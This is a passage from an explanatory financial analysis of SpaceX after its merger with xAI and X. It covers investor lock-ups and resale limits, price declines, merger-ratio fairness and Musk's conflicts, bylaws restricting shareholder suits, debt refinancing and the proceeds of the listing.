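Besides the lock-up, American securities law limited the resale of Series E shares because investors had bought them privately. Under the usual exemption, a non-insider who has held such shares for less than a year must wait to sell until the company has been filing public reports for 90 days. SpaceX reached that point around 9 September.

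Most Series E investors probably could not sell on Nasdaq until about 9 September, although their lock-up allowed them to sell a fifth of their shares from 6 August. By the September date, it allowed them to sell about a third. Foreign investors, such as the Gulf funds, could have sold to a buyer outside the United States from August. SpaceX directors and firms close to them, such as Valor, face stricter rules on how long they must hold stock and how much they can sell.

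At the first-day price of $160.95, Series E investors had a paper gain of 53%, but these rules prevented them from selling. If the investor in the $1 million example was in the 180-day group, they could sell about 7,900 of their 9,495 shares by 7 December, and the rest were due for release a day later. An investor in the longer lock-up could not yet have sold any of the shares it covered.

The releases may also have lowered the price. *SpaceX races toward Musk's $1 trillion dream* (Condon, 2026) pointed out that insiders could start selling just after the August results. The shares fell nearly 14% on 5 August, the day before the first release. Al Jazeera attributed the fall to SpaceX's heavy spending, but some investors may also have sold ahead of the release.

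Fortune (2026) warned that a bigger release of roughly 900 million shares would follow the third-quarter results. The prospectus puts that release at up to 1.3 billion shares and the August one at up to 911.5 million. Including the 24 October release, about 1.6 billion shares became available within three days, two and a half times as many as SpaceX sold in its listing (calculated).

By 27 November the price had dropped to $127.44 (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27*, 2026), 20% below its level on 20 October (calculated). The timing is consistent with selling by former private investors but does not prove it.

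### Did Musk's control of both companies matter?

Musk was a shareholder, director and officer of both SpaceX and xAI, so critics could reasonably suspect him of using SpaceX, the stronger company, to rescue xAI. Two days after the merger took effect, Bloomberg called it a "lifeline" for xAI.

If the merger overvalued xAI, it transferred value from SpaceX's existing shareholders to xAI's, including the Series E investors. Suppose SpaceX was worth $1 trillion, as the merger implied, but xAI was worth $125 billion instead of $250 billion. The combined company would be worth $1.125 trillion. xAI's shareholders would own a fifth of it, worth $225 billion, and would have gained $100 billion at the expense of SpaceX's shareholders. An investor with $1 million in the Series E would have exchanged stock worth $500,000 for stock worth $900,000.

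Many investors owned shares in both companies, which reduces the conflict. Whether Musk gained or lost from the ratio depends on which company he owned a larger share of. He had other reasons to want the merger, such as giving xAI access to SpaceX's cash.

Earlier share prices give a rough check on the merger ratio. In 2025, SpaceX bought back 14.0 million shares for $522 million, or about $186 each on a pre-split basis, and xAI sold its Series D shares at $36.56 each. At those prices, an xAI share was worth about 0.196 of a SpaceX share. The merger ratio was 0.1433, so xAI's shareholders received 27% less than they would have at those prices (calculated).

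This is weak evidence against the claim that Musk tilted the ratio toward xAI, because the two prices may come from different months and neither was set on a stock exchange. SpaceX itself had also bought nearly a third of the Series D. Between those sales and the merger, SpaceX's share price had risen about 2.8-fold, to a level that public investors had not tested.

SpaceX's listing price in June was 28% above the merger price, so its pre-merger shareholders had not lost money since the deal. They might have gained more without xAI, or less, given how much rent xAI's data centers now bring in.

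The bank Morgan Stanley advised SpaceX on the acquisition. An outside adviser can help catch an unreasonable price, but Morgan Stanley was hardly disinterested, because it also helped manage SpaceX's listing and an affiliate was involved in lending to the company. SpaceX planned to adopt a written policy requiring its audit committee to review deals with insiders, but only when it listed its shares, four months after the merger.

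SpaceX's new bylaws make the merger hard to challenge in court. Shareholders usually challenge a deal in which a controlling owner was on both sides through a derivative suit, which they bring on the company's behalf. SpaceX requires shareholders who bring one to own at least 3% of its shares, or about 395 million (calculated). Apart from Musk, the only known shareholders that qualify alone are Alphabet and Valor, and Valor owned xAI stock. Smaller investors can combine their holdings, but Fidelity and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, for example, would have to act together to qualify.

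Shareholders who reach 3% face further obstacles:

- Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith. To win, shareholders must overcome that presumption and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.
- Cases go to the Texas Business Court or, if it declines them, to private arbitration in Houston.
- Shareholders give up the right to a jury, and they cannot sue as a class unless SpaceX agrees.

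SpaceX says the rules on where and how shareholders can sue bring "increased consistency in the application of Texas law", but acknowledges that they may discourage lawsuits or make them more expensive. Consistency benefits a company with millions of possible plaintiffs, but the rules help Musk most in disputes like this one, where he had a personal interest and already controlled the vote. Because SpaceX completed the merger before the bylaws took effect, a court might have to decide whether all of them apply to the merger.

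### Paying off the old debt

SpaceX took on the debts of xAI and X along with their assets. In March 2026 it repaid roughly $17.7 billion, including about $5 billion that xAI had borrowed in June 2025. Nearly all the rest was X's debt, which had effective interest rates of 9.8% and 12.4% at the end of 2025.

Early repayment carried penalties of 6.25% on the xAI notes, 3% on the xAI loans and 7.13% on X's largest fixed-rate loan. If SpaceX paid the penalties in full, they came to about $670 million (calculated). If the interest rate on its new borrowing were four percentage points lower than on the old debt, it would save about $700 million a year and recover the penalties in roughly 12 months.

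SpaceX replaced the old debt with a bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to repay from a larger financing. Several of the banks that managed the listing were among the lenders, so they had another reason to want it to succeed.

*SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year* (Pau and Weinberg, 2026) reported that SpaceX's debt grew from $14 billion to about $23 billion during 2025 and attributed the increase to the merger. But SpaceX had recalculated its accounts as if it had always owned xAI and X, so both figures include those companies' debts. The increase came mostly from xAI's borrowing that year: $5 billion in June and about $4.5 billion through the first Valor lease.

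By the end of March 2026 the debt had reached $29.1 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026). The second Valor lease accounts for most of that increase. The merger had given xAI a richer owner, but SpaceX's cash had fallen from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in three months. At the first quarter's rate of capital expenditure, the remaining cash would have lasted less than five months (calculated), so SpaceX soon needed money too.

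### From private rounds to public markets

The listing solved this problem, at least for a while. SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion. It announced that the banks had also used their full option to buy 83.3 million more shares. This brought the total to about $86.25 billion before fees and expenses, more than four times the Series E (calculated).

The new shares SpaceX issued to raise this money were about 4.9% of the company, while those xAI issued in its $20 billion Series E were about 8% of its stock. The combined stake of former Series E investors fell from 1.5% to 1.4% of SpaceX (calculated).

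| Date | Source of money | Amount | What investors or lenders received |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to early 2026 | Series E, without Tesla | $19.8 billion | xAI preferred stock |
| March 2026 | Tesla | $2 billion | SpaceX common stock |
| June 2026 | Stock market listing | $86.25 billion (calculated) | SpaceX common stock |
| October 2026 | Debt for GPUs | $40 billion | Repayment with interest |

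SpaceX's capital expenditure would use up $86 billion in about 13 months at the pace of the third quarter of 2026 (calculated). SpaceX earned a net profit of $4.4 billion in that quarter, but its capital expenditure exceeded its revenue by $5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026).

The $40 billion of debt for GPUs in October was twice the size of the Series E. At the prices Epoch AI gives, it would buy the servers and networking for about 1.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, slightly more than Colossus 2 had in late November. At the 7.375% rate on February's GPU deal with Valor, interest would be about $3 billion a year. The 1.5-gigawatt and $3 billion figures are calculated.

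Debt suits this kind of spending better than it did in 2025, because SpaceX now has tenants whose rent can cover the interest. Debt also lets shareholders keep any profit above the cost of borrowing. But SpaceX must pay its lenders even if Anthropic and Google leave, and former Series E investors, who no longer have a liquidation preference, would share the losses on the same terms as every other shareholder.
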